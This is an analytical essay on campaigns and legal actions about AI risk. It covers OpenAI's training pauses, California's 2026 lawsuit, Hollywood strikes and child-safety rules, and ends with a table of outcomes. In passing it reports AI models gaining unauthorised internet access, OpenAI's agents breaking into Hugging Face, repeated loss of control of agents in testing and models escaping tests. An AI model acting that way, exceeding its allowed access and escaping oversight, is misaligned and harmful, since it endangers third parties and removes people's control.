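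In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns, which the researchers dispute. They had warned colleagues about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whatever the reason, other employees now have cause to be careful about whom they talk to outside the company.

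Wang had been one of 1,386 people to sign "pacing the frontier", a petition that asks the US government to control the speed of AI development. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of everyone who works at a frontier company. The government has not done what the petition asks. Companies have made smaller changes, such as letting outside researchers inspect their safety work from within. OpenAI tried this with METR, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

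### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own training, something no protest has achieved. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

Incidents seem to have prompted both pauses, and no campaign had demanded either of them specifically. The first announcement came four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the second pause followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Outside pressure may have made the company more willing to stop, since California's attorney general had opened an investigation by early September.

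The second pause lasted 11 days, about as long as the 12-day delay to AI progress that would result from Rystad Energy's scenario of long construction pauses in Texas. However, OpenAI's competitors could continue training during those 11 days. The pause also gave OpenAI time to fix a known fault, whereas developers waiting for a building permit have no particular reason to work on safety.

### Attorneys general and the courts

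State attorneys general had power over OpenAI before any of these incidents, because the company needed their approval to change its corporate structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and more than 50 organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, they wanted to protect charitable assets worth up to $300 billion.

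Bonta let the restructuring go ahead in 2025 but obtained a binding agreement on security. Among other things, it requires an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The petition may have given Bonta more leverage, but he was reviewing the plan anyway.

This is the closest example so far of the bargain that some supporters of data-centre moratoria hope for. An official traded something a frontier developer needed for promises about AI models. It is also a warning, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year after the agreement.

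California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew the models were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California has no law that specifically forbids this, so Bonta relies on a law against unfair business practices and on the old legal idea of a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community in general.

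Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That objection has some merit, because Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed models that escaped from tests, and an order against OpenAI alone would not bind them.

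The case still bears on loss of control more directly than almost anything else campaigners or officials have tried, because it concerns how a company handles its most advanced models before release. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Mowshowitz reports that eight states also want courts to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating self-improving models until it can ensure they share human values. No judge has yet granted any of these requests.

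More suits may follow, since Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, including Texas and Ohio. California sued even though it has a lot to lose. AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

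### Limits on how people use AI

The 2023 Hollywood strikes were an early success against a particular use of AI. Screenwriters stopped work for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers' contract prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, and the actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital copies of performers. The evidence that striking won these terms is very strong, because studios signed the contracts to end the strikes. But the contracts only limit how studios use AI, not how capable it becomes.

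Pressure to protect children has also produced quick results. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board on 5 September, while still reviewing the company's restructuring. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September. In October Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards against self-harm, but vetoed a stricter bill that could have barred children from using many of them.

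These rules do little directly to reduce capability-driven risk, but they have helped indirectly. Conservatives such as Paxton joined the fight against pre-emption because they wanted to protect children.

### Why some campaigns succeed

The successful campaigns have four things in common. They put pressure on someone who could grant the request alone or with a single vote, such as Brockman or the Senate. They asked for something specific, like deleting a clause or withdrawing a donation. People could already see the harm, or at least easily imagine it. And the campaigners had allies inside the institution, whether Republican senators or OpenAI's own researchers.

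SB 1047 had three of these advantages. Newsom could have signed it, its demands were specific, and employees of AI companies supported it. It lacked visible harm, since no AI system had yet done anything like what the bill was meant to prevent. The ignored warnings at OpenAI fit the same pattern. Two employees made a specific request to executives who could grant it, and the executives refused until the models had attacked another company.

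SB 53 is a counterexample, because Newsom signed it before any such attack, but it put a much lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have. The two vetoes and the milder laws that Newsom signed suggest that the burden a demand imposes matters as much as the evidence of harm. A politician or company gives way when refusing looks worse for them than agreeing, so campaigners can either make refusal more damaging or ask for less. Asking for less is easier, but it tends to remove the parts that would have reduced the risk most.

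A few well-known cases cannot prove any of this, especially since the pattern came from those same cases. Failed campaigns also attract less attention, so many may have had all four advantages and still lost.

Opponents of data centres usually have all four. A council can refuse the permit, the request is simple, neighbours can picture the noise and the bills, and some councillors agree with them. This helps explain why they win so often, but it also makes their success weak evidence of whether the same people could win a law on frontier models. The harm from those models was hard to see until July 2026, and the people who can regulate them are further away.

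| Who applied pressure | Demand | Result | Bearing on capability-driven risk | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan alliance, 2025 | Delete the ban on state AI laws | Senate deleted it, 99–1 | Indirect: keeps state safety laws possible | Strong |
| Safety groups and Wiener, 2024 | Sign SB 1047 | Veto | Would have been direct | No success to explain |
| Safety groups and legislators, 2025 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Both became law in milder form | Direct but modest | Moderate |
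| Safety advocates, October 2026 | Strengthen Anthropic's draft bill | Promise to rewrite part of it | Direct if Congress acts | Strong for the promise |
| Safety-funded committees, 2026 | Elect Bores and others | Bores lost; 10 of 17 won | Indirect | Weak |
| Hunger strikers and marchers, 2025–26 | Promise a conditional pause | Supportive remark by Hassabis | Slight so far | Weak |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | Cancel ChatGPT | No known change in safety policy | None | None |
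| OpenAI staff, 2026 | Stop funding opponents of AI rules | Brockman withdrew $25 million | Indirect | Strong |
| No campaign; safety incidents, 2026 | None | OpenAI paused some training twice | Direct but brief | Strong that an incident prompted the second pause |
| Civic groups and attorneys general, 2025 | Halt or set terms for OpenAI's restructuring | Approval with safety commitments | Direct, but did not prevent the break-in | Strong for officials, weak for the petition |
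| California, November 2026 | Court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing | Undecided | Direct if the state wins | Too early |
| Writers and actors, 2023 | Limits on AI in film and television | New contracts | None | Strong |
| Parents and attorneys general, 2025 | Protect children from chatbots | Parental controls and a state law | Slight | Fairly strong |
| Opponents of data centres | Refuse or pause construction | Many local victories | Close to zero directly | Strong in individual cases |
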